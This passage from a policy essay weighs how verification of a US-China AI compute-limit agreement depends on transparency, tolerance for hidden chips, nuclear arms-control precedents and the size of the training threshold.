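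Others think the difference in transparency should determine what an agreement contains. They would set a limit that would be hard to break with hidden chips, ask for more evidence where public records are weak, and tighten the rules later. This approach depends on both governments wanting restraint enough to accept foreign monitors. AI chip production must also stay concentrated enough to track, including inside China, and training methods must improve slowly enough for monitors to keep up.

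The two groups also disagree about how much a small lead matters. In the nuclear debate, people who thought each country needed only enough weapons to retaliate could tolerate some cheating, but those who thought even a modest advantage brought political power could not. An AI lead might be more valuable than a few extra missiles if it let one country improve its models faster and faster. Someone who expects that will tolerate far fewer hidden chips than someone who expects rivals to catch up within months.

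Brown's reply to the senator applies here too, because the risks of an agreement have to be compared with the risks of having none. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, but it also calls for transparency into data centres, and a government can't sabotage a site it hasn't found. In an unrestricted race, neither country would need to find the other's chips, but both could use all their chips to train any model. People who think such a race could end in catastrophe have reason to accept an agreement that leaves considerable uncertainty.

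They also tend to want the strictest limits, which are the hardest to verify. If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, the difference in openness matters a great deal, because monitors would be looking for several hundred thousand chips and would have a better chance of finding them in the United States. If the limit is 10²⁴, they would be looking for a few hundred, and a site that small could escape notice in Ohio almost as easily as in Inner Mongolia.
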